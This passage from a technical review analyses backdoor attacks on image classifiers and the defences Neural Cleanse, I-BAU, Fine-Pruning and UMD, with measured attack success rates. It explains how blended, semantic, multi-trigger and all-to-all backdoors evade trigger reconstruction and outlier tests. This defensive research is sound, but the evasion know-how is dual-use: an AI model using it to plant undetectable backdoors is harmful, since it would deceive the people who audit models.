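An ASR reported "after Neural Cleanse" can depend on the outlier test as well as on the unlearning. If the test flags no label and the software returns the model unchanged, the ASR stays the same, which is no evidence about unlearning. Software that fine-tunes the model anyway might produce a low ASR for the same attack. Two papers can therefore report opposite figures without giving conflicting evidence about whether unlearning works. If both the ASR and the clean accuracy match those of the unrepaired model to the last decimal, the software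 probably skipped the repair.

A forced repair seems likely to do badly because the extra training in these attacks already has much the same form as unlearning. An input-aware model has been trained on thousands of images with the wrong pattern and the right label, and its backdoor still works, so training it on one more wrong pattern may have little effect.

The repair may still partly succeed. The attack maintains the backdoor by repeatedly training the model on correctly triggered images with the target label. The repair uses no such images, so the model may gradually lose the behaviour. The network may also use the same late-stage neurons for every triggered image, even though the pixels differ. Cheng and colleagues found that a search in feature space detected both the input-aware attack and WaNet, which suggests that their triggers have something in common there. If fine-tuning weakens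 that common part, it can disable the backdoor for all images.

### Unlearning without first flagging a label

A defender can avoid the detection miss by leaving out the outlier test. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, look for a perturbation δ that makes the model misclassify the defender's *n* clean images, and train the weights θ to resist it:

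$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner problem is to find the δ, of size at most *C*, that gives the highest average loss *L* on the correct labels *y*ᵢ. The outer problem is to change the weights to reduce that loss. The defender doesn't have to guess the target label, and the repair runs on every model, suspicious or not.

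Zeng and colleagues treat reconstruction followed by unlearning as a special case of this formula that solves the two problems separately and ignores how they affect each other. Simply alternating between the two problems, with a standard method for finding δ, lowered the ASR slowly overall, and the results varied widely across 20 runs. Their own algorithm, I-BAU, therefore accounts for how the best δ changes as the weights change.

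The formula assumes that the same δ is added to every image, although Zeng and colleagues write that it assumes nothing about the trigger except a limit on its size. Input-aware patterns, hidden strings and warps all violate this assumption. The method could still remove such backdoors, but only if resistance to one shared perturbation transfers to a trigger that changes with the image. Instead of failing to detect the backdoor, the method may fail to remove it, which an experiment can at least measure.

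### Plain fine-tuning often removes these backdoors

Evasive triggers are not necessarily hard to remove. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored VGG11 models, which are fairly small image classifiers, on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data. They used random crops and flips but no reconstructed trigger. They also tried Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network.

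| Attack | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy before / after fine-tuning | ASR after Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00% | 1.74% | 92.02% / 89.31% | 0.53% |
| Input-aware | 99.65% | 2.78% | 91.70% / 87.74% | 0.17% |
| Hidden string (Li and colleagues) | 99.96% | 2.72% | 91.67% / 87.73% | 14.27% |
| WaNet | 98.57% | 1.37% | 91.22% / 89.56% | 1.07% |
| LOTUS | 93.80% | 46.90% | 91.54% / 88.10% | 44.90% |

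Fine-tuning alone nearly eliminated the input-aware, hidden-string and WaNet backdoors, and lowered clean accuracy by about two to four percentage points. If a defender had unlearned a useless pattern on these models with the same data and training schedule, the ASR would probably have fallen too, and the defender would have attributed the drop to the pattern. Similarly, in Abdelraheem and colleagues' work on CLIP, plain fine-tuning weakened a warping trigger more than unlearning a reconstructed copy did.

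In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the plainly visible BadNets patch disappeared as completely as the invisible triggers, so their suggestion that invisible triggers do not persist through retraining can't be the whole explanation. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, BadNets backdoors kept an ASR above 93% after training on clean images. Their repair was a single pass without random crops or flips, on different datasets and networks. Cheng and colleagues' models lost clean accuracy, which suggests that their fine-tuning changed the weights much more.

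LOTUS is the exception, with about half its ASR left. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the link between each patch and its group of images is hard to unlearn. But the input-aware attack also ties each trigger to its image, if anything more tightly, and its ASR fell to 2.78%. Their comparison therefore doesn't show why LOTUS is more durable.

The results for Fine-Pruning seem to contradict the attack papers. Nguyen and Tran write that Fine-Pruning cannot remove the input-aware backdoor or WaNet, yet in the table both are almost gone. The attack papers plot accuracy against the number of neurons removed, so their plots appear to cover only the pruning half of the method. Cheng and colleagues followed the original procedure, which includes fine-tuning, and that step alone is enough to explain the low figures. The networks also differ, with ResNet-18 variants in the attack papers and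 VGG11 in the tests by Cheng and colleagues.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* that after a defender disables the neurons behind a backdoor, fine-tuning on clean data to recover lost accuracy can raise the ASR again. They use BackdoorBench's default attacks, including input-aware, hidden-string and WaNet triggers, with 10% of the training data poisoned.

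Lin and colleagues also found a possible reason why a repair can affect these backdoors without a copy of the trigger. They took models with BadNets, input-aware, hidden-string and WaNet backdoors, and trained one copy of each to misclassify clean images and another to stop giving triggered images the target label. The neurons that changed most in the first copy tended to change most in the second. The backdoor and ordinary classification therefore seem to share many neurons, so training on clean images can disturb the backdoor. Fine-tuning that restores those neurons to recover clean accuracy may also restore the backdoor, so a low ASR measured before that last step may not hold after it.

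## Large, blended and semantic triggers

The search can also miss a trigger because it is large. Unlike a warp, both a white square covering a fifth of a traffic sign and a cartoon laid faintly over a whole photograph fit the mask-and-pattern form exactly. Neural Cleanse still tends to return a different trigger, because its objective penalises every pixel the mask covers.

### How the size penalty becomes a bias

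Neural Cleanse minimises the classification loss ℓ plus λ times the mask size. Suppose that both the planted trigger *P* and some smaller pattern *S* reach the target label. The search scores *S* as better whenever

$$\ell_S + \lambda|m_S| \;<\; \ell_P + \lambda|m_P| \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \ell_S - \ell_P \;<\; \lambda\big(|m_P| - |m_S|\big)$$

So the search can select *S* even if *S* is worse at producing the target label, provided the saving in size outweighs the extra loss. The size penalty helps the defender when the planted trigger is tiny, because a smaller pattern would save little or nothing and the penalty rules out large patterns such as a complete airplane, but it hurts the defender when the planted trigger covers the image.

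This illustration uses a 32×32 image, λ = 0.001 and invented losses. The 64-pixel patch is about as large as the median mask in the published traffic-sign classifier, where most labels had not been attacked.

| Pattern | Mask size | Loss | Loss + λ × mask size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted 3×3 white square | 9 | 0.02 | 0.029 |
| Patch that was not planted | 64 | 0.10 | 0.164 |
| Planted image, mixed in at 20% everywhere | 204.8 | 0.02 | 0.225 |

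In a model with the white-square backdoor, the square scores much better than the patch. In a model with the blended backdoor, the patch scores better, although the planted image is better at producing the target label. The planted image would score better only if λ were below about 0.0006. Requiring the pattern to flip 99% of images doesn't help either, because any smaller pattern that meets the requirement still scores better.

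The effect of unlearning the smaller pattern depends on what that pattern is. If it is a fragment of the planted trigger, unlearning it can still remove most of the backdoor, as happened with a much smaller copy of the trigger on the PubFig faces. But if it is a patch that would work on a clean model too, there is little reason to expect unlearning it to affect the backdoor.

### Larger squares

In a test on traffic signs, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square trigger from 4×4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16×16 (25%), and the reconstructed mask grew with it. Once the trigger exceeded 14×14 pixels (about 19%), the mask was no longer unusually small compared with the masks for clean labels, and the anomaly index fell below the threshold.

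The limit on trigger size was 18% of the image for the handwritten digit model, which has 10 labels, and 39% for the YouTube face model, which has 1,283. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much of an image the search has to change to reach a clean label, which they say tends to increase with the number of labels. Complicated patterns hindered the search much less than large ones. When they replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels, the search still detected every backdoor, and unlearning reduced the ASR to below 4.2%.

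They do not report the attack success rate (ASR) after unlearning for the oversized squares, so the test shows only that detection fails. The reconstructed masks grew with the planted squares, which suggests the search was still finding something related to them. A defender who unlearned the reconstructed pattern for every label, flagged or not, might have removed these backdoors.

### A faint image over the whole input

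The Blend attack, also called Blended, mixes a second picture into every pixel of an image. *Wicked Oddities* (2024), a study of which images an attacker should poison, uses a typical setting of a Hello Kitty cartoon blended at a strength of 0.2, so each triggered image is 80% original and 20% cartoon.

A mask of 0.2 at every pixel, with the cartoon as the pattern, reproduces this trigger exactly. On a 32×32 image that mask has a size of 204.8, slightly more than the 196 of a 14×14 white square. The size penalty for a faint cartoon is therefore as large as the penalty for the squares at which detection failed.

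In *UNICORN*, four older search methods still found patterns that made models backdoored with Blend or SIG (the stripe attack described below) assign the target label to about 87% to 92% of images. The defender can unlearn such a pattern, but its success rate doesn't show whether it is related to the cartoon.

Whether the planted trigger still works after a repair depends partly on the repair method. In Abdelraheem and colleagues' CLIP models, gradient ascent on a reconstructed trigger left the backdoor for a blended noise pattern mostly intact, while TBAR nearly removed it using the same kind of reconstruction.

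*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports an attack success rate above 95% for Blend on CIFAR-10 after unlearning, measured with the substitute pattern used in the unlearning rather than the planted image. The fine-tuning had failed to suppress the pattern it was training against, so the result can't show whether unlearning a substitute transfers to the planted trigger.

### Stripes, and attacks that keep the labels correct

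SIG adds a wave of light and dark stripes to the image. For a pixel in column *j* of an image *W* pixels wide, the new brightness is

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi f j}{W}\right)$$

*Wicked Oddities* sets Δ to 20, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and *f* to 6, which gives six faint waves across the picture.

A mask can only approximate the stripes, because it replaces part of a pixel instead of adding to it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stripes add at most 0.08 to a pixel. Mixing in 16% white raises a mid-grey pixel by 0.08, but raises a pixel that is already at 0.9 by only 0.016. A mask that matches the stripes on mid-grey pixels has a total size of about 100 on a 32×32 image, which is half the size of Blend's mask but still larger than the 64-pixel patch.

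SIG is also a clean-label attack. The attacker adds the stripes only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label in the poisoned training set is correct.

Lin and colleagues tested several repairs of a SIG backdoor on CIFAR-10:

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.48% | 98.27% |
| Neural Cleanse | 84.48% | 98.27% |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 90.80% | 2.37% |
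| Neural Attention Distillation | 90.02% | 10.66% |
| Fine-Pruning | 89.10% | 26.20% |

Neural Attention Distillation trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself.

Neural Cleanse left both figures unchanged, so it almost certainly skipped the repair. Fine-tuning on clean images, without reconstructing a trigger, removed nearly the whole backdoor.

The clean accuracy suggests why that was so easy. Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set, which is the size of one CIFAR-10 class. If SIG altered only images of the target class, then every airplane in the training data carried stripes, and the model was never trained on a plain one. Fine-tuning would supply the missing plain airplanes, which fits the rise in accuracy of more than six percentage points. An attacker who poisons only part of the class leaves plain images in the training data. *Wicked Oddities* poisons a tenth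 of the target class, and its attack also keeps the anomaly index below 2.

A clean-label attack on handwritten digits shows a similar pattern. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) used fixed noise as the trigger and gave Neural Cleanse the target label. Neural Cleanse then lowered the ASR from 100% to 4.77% and raised clean accuracy from 89.02% to 97.74%. Fine-Pruning, which uses no reconstructed trigger, lowered the ASR to 14.68%, so the reconstruction may account for only the last ten points of the drop.

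### Narcissus

*NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) presents a clean-label attack that needs far fewer poisoned images. The attacker trains a stand-in model and uses it to compute a faint, image-wide pattern that makes pictures of the target class look even more typical of that class. On CIFAR-10, adding the pattern to 25 training images (0.05%) gave an ASR of 97.10% and a clean accuracy of 95.34%.

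Zeng and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse 5,000 clean images, and it flagged no label. TABOR, a related search that also considers the loss of each reconstructed trigger, found nothing suspicious either. The team did no unlearning afterwards, so neither method has a post-repair ASR. They explain that both searches assume a localised trigger, while their trigger covers the whole image. The patterns found for clean labels were also spread over the image, they add, so the target label did not stand out.

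Repairs that don't need a flagged label also worked poorly. Fine-Pruning left an attack success rate of 90.8% to 96.5%, depending on its settings. I-BAU did better, but its results varied from round to round, and the backdoor still had some effect after 100 rounds. During those rounds, I-BAU began to find and unlearn recognisable features of ordinary classes, and clean accuracy fell. Zeng and colleagues conclude that their trigger is as persistent as the features the model uses to classify clean inputs, so removing it damages the model.

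### Triggers made of ordinary content

A semantic trigger is something that could appear in an ordinary photograph, such as a pair of sunglasses, a photo filter or two everyday objects together. Even a defender who guesses the trigger can't always unlearn it by relabeling images that contain it.

Unlearning a white square does the model almost no harm, because the square carries no information about what an image shows. Suppose an attacker makes a red umbrella the trigger for "bus" in a model that also has an umbrella class. The defender pastes red umbrellas into other pictures, keeps the old labels and fine-tunes the model. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger, but also to ignore evidence it needs to recognise umbrellas. The old label may also be wrong, since a picture of a dog half hidden behind an umbrella is also a picture of an umbrella.

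If the trigger is an umbrella together with a bicycle, neither object activates the backdoor alone. Training the model to ignore umbrellas damages its recognition of a legitimate class and may leave its response to the pair intact. A filter trigger causes fewer labelling problems, because a stop sign seen through a filter is still a stop sign. But it is hard to reconstruct, because a filter changes each pixel according to its original colour, which a fixed mask and pattern can only approximate. Feature-space searches try to cover such triggers.

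Veldanda and Garg measured how Neural Cleanse's unlearning affects several triggers of this kind. They had to give Neural Cleanse the target label for the last three triggers in the table.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after Fine-Pruning | ASR after Neural Cleanse | Clean accuracy before / after Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-it note on traffic signs | 99.82% | 99.69% | 12.39% | 95.46% / 95.24% |
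| "Gotham" photo filter on traffic signs | 90.06% | 45.5% | 28.99% | 95.08% / 95.8% |
| Lipstick on faces | 91.51% | 90.53% | 28.44% | 97.19% / 97.14% |
| Sunglasses on faces | 99.98% | 95.97% | 38.09% | 97.89% / 95.74% |
| Yellow triangle and red square together (CIFAR-10) | 99.9% | 99.62% | 99.82% | 87.71% / 88.59% |

After unlearning, only the Post-it note's ASR falls below 20%, which Veldanda and Garg call a generous standard for success. The patterns recovered for the sunglasses had the wrong size, shape and colour. Unlearning them still cut the ASR by more than 60 percentage points, but the attack continued to succeed more than one time in three. Fine-Pruning, which also trains on clean images, barely weakened the sunglasses backdoor, so unlearning the inaccurate patterns probably caused much of the reduction. For the filter, Fine-Pruning alone halved the ASR, so the evidence that unlearning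 the recovered patterns weakened the real backdoor is weaker.

The size penalty can't easily explain the failure on the two shapes, because a mask can express both patches and Neural Cleanse had the correct label. The backdoor responds only to the two shapes together, so the search may have found another pattern that bypasses the backdoor, but Veldanda and Garg do not show what the search recovered.

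They also tried a search by Qiao and colleagues that requires the trigger's size and location in advance. With that information and the target label, it reduced the ASR of the sunglasses to 1.88%, but clean accuracy fell from 97.89% to 77.64%. One possible reason is that sunglasses cover the eyes, which are important for face recognition. Repeatedly training the model to name people with their eyes covered could disturb how it recognises everyone.

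### Can clean images replace the reconstruction?

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, argue that defenders don't need to reconstruct image-wide triggers. Their repair freezes the network's weights and trains a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. It first runs a search much like Neural Cleanse's. If the recovered mask is compact, the method trains the adapter to ignore the pattern. If the mask is large and diffuse, the method discards the pattern and trains the adapter briefly on clean images. Arazzi and Nocera reason that an image-wide trigger relies on many of the features that clean images also use, so ordinary training disturbs it.

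Tests of the Blend attack covered four datasets and four network designs, with 20% of the training data poisoned and clean data equal to 5% of the training set. After repair, the average attack success rate was 3.2% on traffic signs, 7.3% on CIFAR-100, 13.6% on CIFAR-10 and 48.5% on handwritten digits.

However, the figures don't isolate the effect of training on clean images. Arazzi and Nocera label their detailed results as unlearning with a reconstructed trigger, but note that their method would send the worst cases to clean training instead. One of those cases is Blend on digits in a DenseNet, with an ASR of 55%. Either that figure comes from unlearning and they give no separate result for clean training, or it comes from clean training, which then failed to remove the backdoor.

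For the final model, they also chose the version saved during repair that had the lowest ASR among those whose clean accuracy had dropped by no more than five points. A real defender could not do this, because measuring the ASR requires the planted trigger, which they assume the defender does not have.

This matters most for the one exception they report, an image-wide trigger trained to keep the network's internal geometry looking clean. During repair, its ASR swung between 0% and 100% from one pass over the data to the next. Knowing when the backdoor is off requires testing with the real trigger, so a defender who doesn't have it might stop the repair when the backdoor is fully on.

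Other results are mixed. Lin and colleagues' SIG model supports the claim, though its lack of plain airplanes may explain the success. Narcissus survived Fine-Pruning, which counts against the claim. These experiments and Arazzi and Nocera's differ in poisoning rate, training schedule and which parts of the network they changed, so they don't show how well a clean pass works in general. Even for a simple BadNets patch, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found in *TARE* that fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all eleven models trained with BackdoorBench, but from only one of the eight trained with their own setup.

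Arazzi and Nocera also repaired networks backdoored with Narcissus. Given the correct target label, they reduced its ASR on CIFAR-10 from about 100% to between 0.0% and 8.7% in four networks. Clean accuracy fell by 1.9 to 4.9 points in three of them and by 14 points in the vision transformer. It isn't clear what the adapter unlearned, because the main text describes the reconstructed Narcissus triggers as large and diffuse, while an appendix gives their size as 30 to 50 pixels. If the appendix is right, unlearning a small patch also weakened a trigger that covers the whole image.

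The repair was less reliable without the target label. Unlearning a pattern for all ten classes of the VGG-19 model left the ASR at 100% and lowered clean accuracy by 13.4 points. A narrower version tries a few suspected classes and keeps the repair that lowers the ASR most. It worked on three of the four networks but left the ASR at 76.2% on VGG-19, where the true target was not among the suspected classes. Comparing the repairs by ASR again requires the planted trigger.

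## Several triggers and several target labels

Neural Cleanse searches for one trigger that sends images of every class to one label, and its outlier test assumes that most labels are clean. Wang and colleagues justify that assumption by arguing that an attacker who plants many backdoors in one model is more likely to be caught. But an attacker can defeat the search or the test with ordinary small square triggers by changing how many there are and which labels they target.

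| Arrangement | Example | What a search for one label faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared label | A white square in any of nine places turns every image into "frog" | Several equally good answers |
| Separate labels | A white square means "frog", a red one "cat", a blue one "dog" | A good answer for each of many labels |
| Source-specific | A white square turns cats into "frog" and does nothing to other animals | A trigger that fails on most images |
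| All-to-all | The same white square turns cats into "dog", dogs into "frog" and frogs into "cat" | A trigger that sends most images to other labels |

### Nine squares, one label

Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers in a traffic-sign model, each a 4×4-pixel white square placed in a corner, along an edge or in the centre. Each trigger had an attack success rate above 90%, and one run of the search and repair patched only one of them.

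The search returns one square because it scores a single mask and pattern. A mask over one square has size 16 and already produces the target label. A mask over all nine would have size 144 and barely lower the classification loss, so the penalty on mask size rules it out. Gradient descent settles on one square, and the result does not reveal the other eight.

Once that square is unlearned, a second search has to find a different trigger. After three rounds, all nine squares had an ASR below 5%. If each round had disabled only the square it found, six would still have worked, so unlearning some squares must have weakened others. This is plausible for squares that differ only in position, because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image. Clean images probably contributed little, since they had barely weakened a single square on traffic signs.

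Repeated rounds are less promising when the triggers have less in common. The defender doesn't know how many triggers there are, and stops when the outlier test flags nothing. The remaining triggers may be too large to flag, or have a form the search can't represent. A round can also target a pattern nobody planted. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports that such patterns often still work after a repair, so finding all the planted triggers may not be enough.

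### Ten kinds of trigger in one model

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, planted ten triggers in the same CIFAR-10 models, putting each on 1% of the training images. The triggers included a single pixel, a checkerboard, a blended image, SIG's stripes, an input-aware pattern and WaNet's warp. When all ten shared a target label, their average ASR across four network designs was 98.50%, and clean accuracy was 95.69%. So one model can contain a set of triggers that no single search method covers.

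Evidence is mixed on whether unlearning one trigger would weaken the others. In plots of the networks' internal activations, images with different triggers formed separate clusters, which suggests little transfer. But when Li and colleagues planted triggers one after another, some backdoors also responded to other triggers. For example, the checkerboard backdoor responded to the Trojan, blended and input-aware triggers 100% of the time.

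Planting a new trigger could also disable an old one. The single-pixel trigger's ASR fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after training on the checkerboard, and to 2.48% after training on the Trojan trigger. The effect was not always permanent. The checkerboard's ASR dropped to 45%, then returned to 100% after training on the input-aware trigger.

Li and colleagues also tried several repairs that do not reconstruct a trigger, including fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, with 500 clean images. They report that none fully eliminated any of the ten triggers, a strict standard that a repair would fail even if it left an ASR of only a few percent. They used Neural Cleanse only as a detector, so their experiments don't show how well repeated rounds of unlearning would have worked.

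*Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports a related result for methods that erase a concept from an image generator. When three random strings were triggers for the same target, all three still worked to some extent after erasure. After two of the methods, one string worked about 15 percentage points better than another, so testing only one trigger can be misleading about the others.

### When users plant their own triggers

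Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, use backdoors to check whether a company has deleted a user's data on request. Users can't normally tell whether the company's model still depends on their data, so Sommer and colleagues propose that they put a private trigger on part of it before handing it over. Each user picks four random pixels and a random target label. If the trigger still works after the deletion request, the company probably kept the data.

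A dishonest company could try to hide this by repairing the model, so Sommer and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse. They ran it on each user's data and unlearned the recovered patterns one after another. These are the average success rates when 5% of users planted triggers:

| Dataset | ASR before repair | ASR after repair | ASR after repair, triggers absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwriting) | 95.60% | 66.61% | 10.46% |
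| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 99.98% | 71.03% | 10.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.67% | 75.90% | 10.99% |
| ImageNet | 93.87% | 85.16% | 0.11% |

The last column is roughly chance level for ten classes, or for a thousand in the case of ImageNet. The repair therefore left most of each backdoor in place, whereas in Wang and colleagues' single-trigger tests it brought the ASR to 6.70% or less. As a larger share of users planted triggers, the repair became even less effective and, on ImageNet, also reduced clean accuracy from 76% to 72%.

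Some triggers in this setup share a label and others don't, because users choose their labels at random and there are often more users than classes. Neural Cleanse is meant to run its search on clean images, but the users' data included triggered images with false labels, so the results at 5% may not be due to the number of triggers alone. The further decline as more users took part is better evidence that the number matters.

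### How infected labels hide one another

If each trigger has its own target label, the outlier test can fail even when the search works perfectly. Infected labels have small masks, so a few of them stand out against the clean labels. When there are many, they lower the median mask size and increase the typical distance from it, so each one looks less unusual.

In this invented ten-label model, every infected label has a mask size of 16, and the clean labels have sizes between 55 and 79:

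| Infected labels | Median mask size | Scaled deviation | Anomaly index of an infected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5 | 11.1 | 4.45 |
| 3 | 59.5 | 15.6 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 35.5 | 28.9 | 0.67 |

With four infected labels, the index falls below the threshold of 2, although every infected mask is still less than a third the size of the smallest clean one.

Wang and colleagues found similar limits in real models. They could detect up to 3 infected labels out of 10 on handwritten digits, 8 out of 43 on traffic signs and 375 out of 1,283 on YouTube faces. An attacker can easily exceed the first two limits, because the digit and traffic-sign models could hold a trigger for every label without losing accuracy. In the YouTube model, the average ASR dropped once more than 15.6% of labels had a trigger.

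The search still recovered a good copy of the trigger for every infected label. When all 43 traffic-sign labels were infected, unlearning all the reconstructed triggers cut the average ASR to 2.83%. A defender can therefore avoid this failure by ignoring the outlier test and patching every label, at the risk of unlearning useful features of clean classes.

In their I-BAU paper, Zeng and colleagues planted seven triggers, each with its own target label. On CIFAR-10, where these were seven of the ten labels, Neural Cleanse found no trigger. On traffic signs, it lowered the average ASR from 99.37% to 10.87%, but clean accuracy fell from 97.18% to 68.72%, and the blended-image trigger still succeeded 46.89% of the time. Fine-Pruning, which uses no reconstructed trigger, left an average ASR of 9.38% and a clean accuracy of 99.36%. So the low average ASR after Neural Cleanse is not good evidence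 that its reconstructions helped.

### A trigger that works on one class

Suppose a model has ten equally common classes, and a white square makes it label cats, but no other class, as "frog". Even if the square works on every cat, it works on only 11% of the images that aren't frogs, far below the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires. ASR therefore has to be measured on cats alone.

Wang and colleagues suggest searching for a trigger separately for each pair of source and target classes, using only images from the source class. They planted a backdoor for one pair in a digit model and report that both detection and repair succeeded.

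However, a small change is often enough to turn images of one class into another, even in a clean model. In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) applied an outlier test directly to the sizes of the triggers recovered for every pair of classes. The test flagged all ten of their clean CIFAR-10 models as backdoored.

Ordinary source-specific backdoors are also less specific than the attacker intends. In models that Xiang and colleagues poisoned for one source-target pair, the trigger caused more than 80% of images from some other classes to be classified as the same target. This makes the backdoor easier to find, but an attacker can reduce the spillover by training on triggered images from the other classes with their correct labels.

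### Why an all-to-all backdoor has no target label to find

With cats, dogs and frogs as the only classes, the planted square of an all-to-all attack has these effects:

| Image | Label without the square | Label with the square | Label that a search for "dog" rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | dog | dog |
| Dog | dog | frog | dog |
| Frog | frog | cat | dog |

The square makes the model answer "dog" for one image in three, as often as it does with no trigger. If the model gives its chosen label a probability of 97% and each of the others 1.5%, the average loss for "dog" is 2.81 with or without the square. The search also penalizes the square for its size, so the square scores worse than leaving the images unchanged.

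A pattern that sent all three animals to "dog" would have a loss of about 0.03. The search therefore moves toward such a pattern, perhaps something that looks like a dog, and away from the square. The searches for "cat" and "frog" have the same problem. Because the attack treats all three labels alike, no label has an unusually small mask. Leaving dogs out of the search for "dog" doesn't solve the problem, because the square would still fail on frogs. With ten classes, the square would fail on eight of the remaining nine.

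Zeng and colleagues repaired a CIFAR-10 model that had an all-to-all backdoor triggered by a white square. DeepInspect, like Neural Cleanse and TABOR, reconstructs triggers, but it trains an extra network to produce them for all labels at once.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.38% | 85.02% |
| Neural Cleanse | 85.38% | 82.88% |
| DeepInspect | 84.74% | 56.38% |
| TABOR | No trigger found | No trigger found |
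| Fine-Pruning | 84.48% | 66.46% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 75.70% | 2.34% |
| I-BAU | 80.34% | 10.46% |

The ASR before repair is close to the maximum, even though it looks low. As Zeng and colleagues point out, the model has to recognise an image's true class before it can give the next one, so clean accuracy limits the ASR. A repair can therefore lower the ASR just by damaging the model. On traffic signs, Neural Attention Distillation cut the ASR to 0.42% but left a clean accuracy of 25.53%.

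Neural Cleanse changed both the clean accuracy and the ASR, so it evidently did fine-tune the model. This means the repair failed, not just the detection. Completely removing the backdoor to just one of the ten labels would have lowered the average ASR by about 8.5 percentage points, but it fell by only 2.1.

On traffic signs, TABOR did find something to unlearn, and the ASR fell from 95.42% to 47.07%. I-BAU lowered it to 0.04%, with a clean accuracy of 99.13%. I-BAU's search suits this attack better because it needs no target label. In the three-class example, the planted square changes every label, so it would score well in I-BAU's search on all three images.

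### Searching source–target pairs

Xiang and colleagues' method, UMD, looks for a group of class pairs that respond to the same trigger. It first reconstructs a separate trigger for each ordered pair, such as cat to dog, using images of the source class. *K* classes give *K*(*K* − 1) pairs, so the method runs 90 searches for ten classes and 1,806 for the 43 traffic-sign classes. Each search is for a trigger that flips 90% of the source images to the target class. Neural Cleanse's 99% threshold would be too strict because the planted all-to-all triggers worked on only about 87% to 91% of CIFAR-10 images.

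The next step tests the trigger from each pair on every other pair. Write δₐ for the trigger reconstructed for pair *a*, and *s*ᵦ and *t*ᵦ for the source and target of another pair *b*. The transferability from *a* to *b* is

$$T_{a\to b} = \Pr\big[f(\delta_a(x)) = t_b \;\big|\; x \text{ belongs to class } s_b\big]$$

Transferability is measured between class pairs before any repair, so it does not show how unlearning one trigger affects another. If the search for a cat-to-dog trigger recovers the planted square, the same pattern will also turn dogs into "frog" and frogs into "cat", so its transferability to both pairs is close to 1. A pattern that merely adds dog-like features to cats would not be expected to turn dogs into "frog".

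UMD then builds a set *A* of suspicious pairs. It starts with two pairs whose triggers transfer well and adds others one at a time, with at most one pair per source class. It keeps the set with the highest score:

$$H(A) = \min_{a\in A}\frac{\sum_{b\in A,\,b\neq a}(T_{a\to b}+T_{b\to a})}{2(|A|-1)} \;-\; \max_{c\notin A}\frac{\sum_{a\in A}T_{a\to c}}{|A|}$$

The first term is the average transferability between the set's weakest member and the rest. The second is how well the set's triggers work on the outside pair they affect most. In the three-class example, the three backdoored pairs would ideally score 1 − 0 = 1. Xiang and colleagues prove that a backdoored pair's trigger transfers at least as well to another backdoored pair as to a clean one, but the proof assumes a perfect attack and a perfect search.

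Even a clean model has a highest-scoring set of pairs, so UMD finishes with an outlier test on trigger size. The test compares the median inverse size in that set with the median for all other pairs. It also uses only those other pairs to compute the deviation, so infected pairs can't distort the baseline as they do in Neural Cleanse. The threshold rises with the number of pairs and is about 3.2 for a ten-class model with ten suspicious pairs.

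Xiang and colleagues tested both methods on all-to-all attacks in which each class had a randomly chosen target. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The fifth column counts only models that UMD had flagged.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse: clean / attacked models flagged | UMD: clean / attacked models flagged | UMD searches per trigger type | Backdoored pairs UMD found | UMD time per model |
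|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% / 30% | 10% / 95% | 90 | 98% | 0.3 hours |
| Traffic signs | 10% / 35% | 10% / 100% | 1,806 | 86% | 2.5 hours |
| Imagenette | 10% / 15% | 20% / 100% | 90 | 65% | 4.3 hours |

On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged clean models more often than attacked ones, so its few detections there are not evidence that it can detect the attack. UMD detected nearly all the attacked models but missed about a third of the backdoored pairs on Imagenette, so a repair would not directly unlearn the backdoor for those pairs.

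For CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues also repaired the models that UMD had flagged by unlearning each reconstructed trigger on images of its source class. The average attack success rate fell to 11.2% or less for attacks on two, five, eight and all ten source classes. In the all-to-all models, clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

This is much better than the 82.88% that Neural Cleanse left in Zeng and colleagues' test, which suggests that unlearning works on all-to-all backdoors once the search covers the right pairs. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks and triggers differed and Xiang and colleagues don't report results for repair with clean images alone. Fine-Pruning left 66.46% in Zeng and colleagues' test, which suggests that clean images alone would not have been enough.

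UMD can also handle triggers with different target labels if it selects several sets of pairs instead of one. In ten models with three triggers each, it identified 28 of the 30 triggers and wrongly accepted two other sets. It is less suited to several triggers that share a label, because the search for each pair returns only one pattern.

The number of searches grows with the square of the number of classes. A face-recognition model with 1,283 labels has 1,644,806 pairs of source and target labels. At the 14.6 seconds that Wang and colleagues needed per label, searching them all would take about 278 days, although a search on one source class may be faster. Wang and colleagues suggest testing groups of classes together and then dividing the suspicious groups, which would multiply the computation of the ordinary search by log *K* instead of *K*, but they leave detailed evaluation to future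 work.

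## When the search finds a different shortcut

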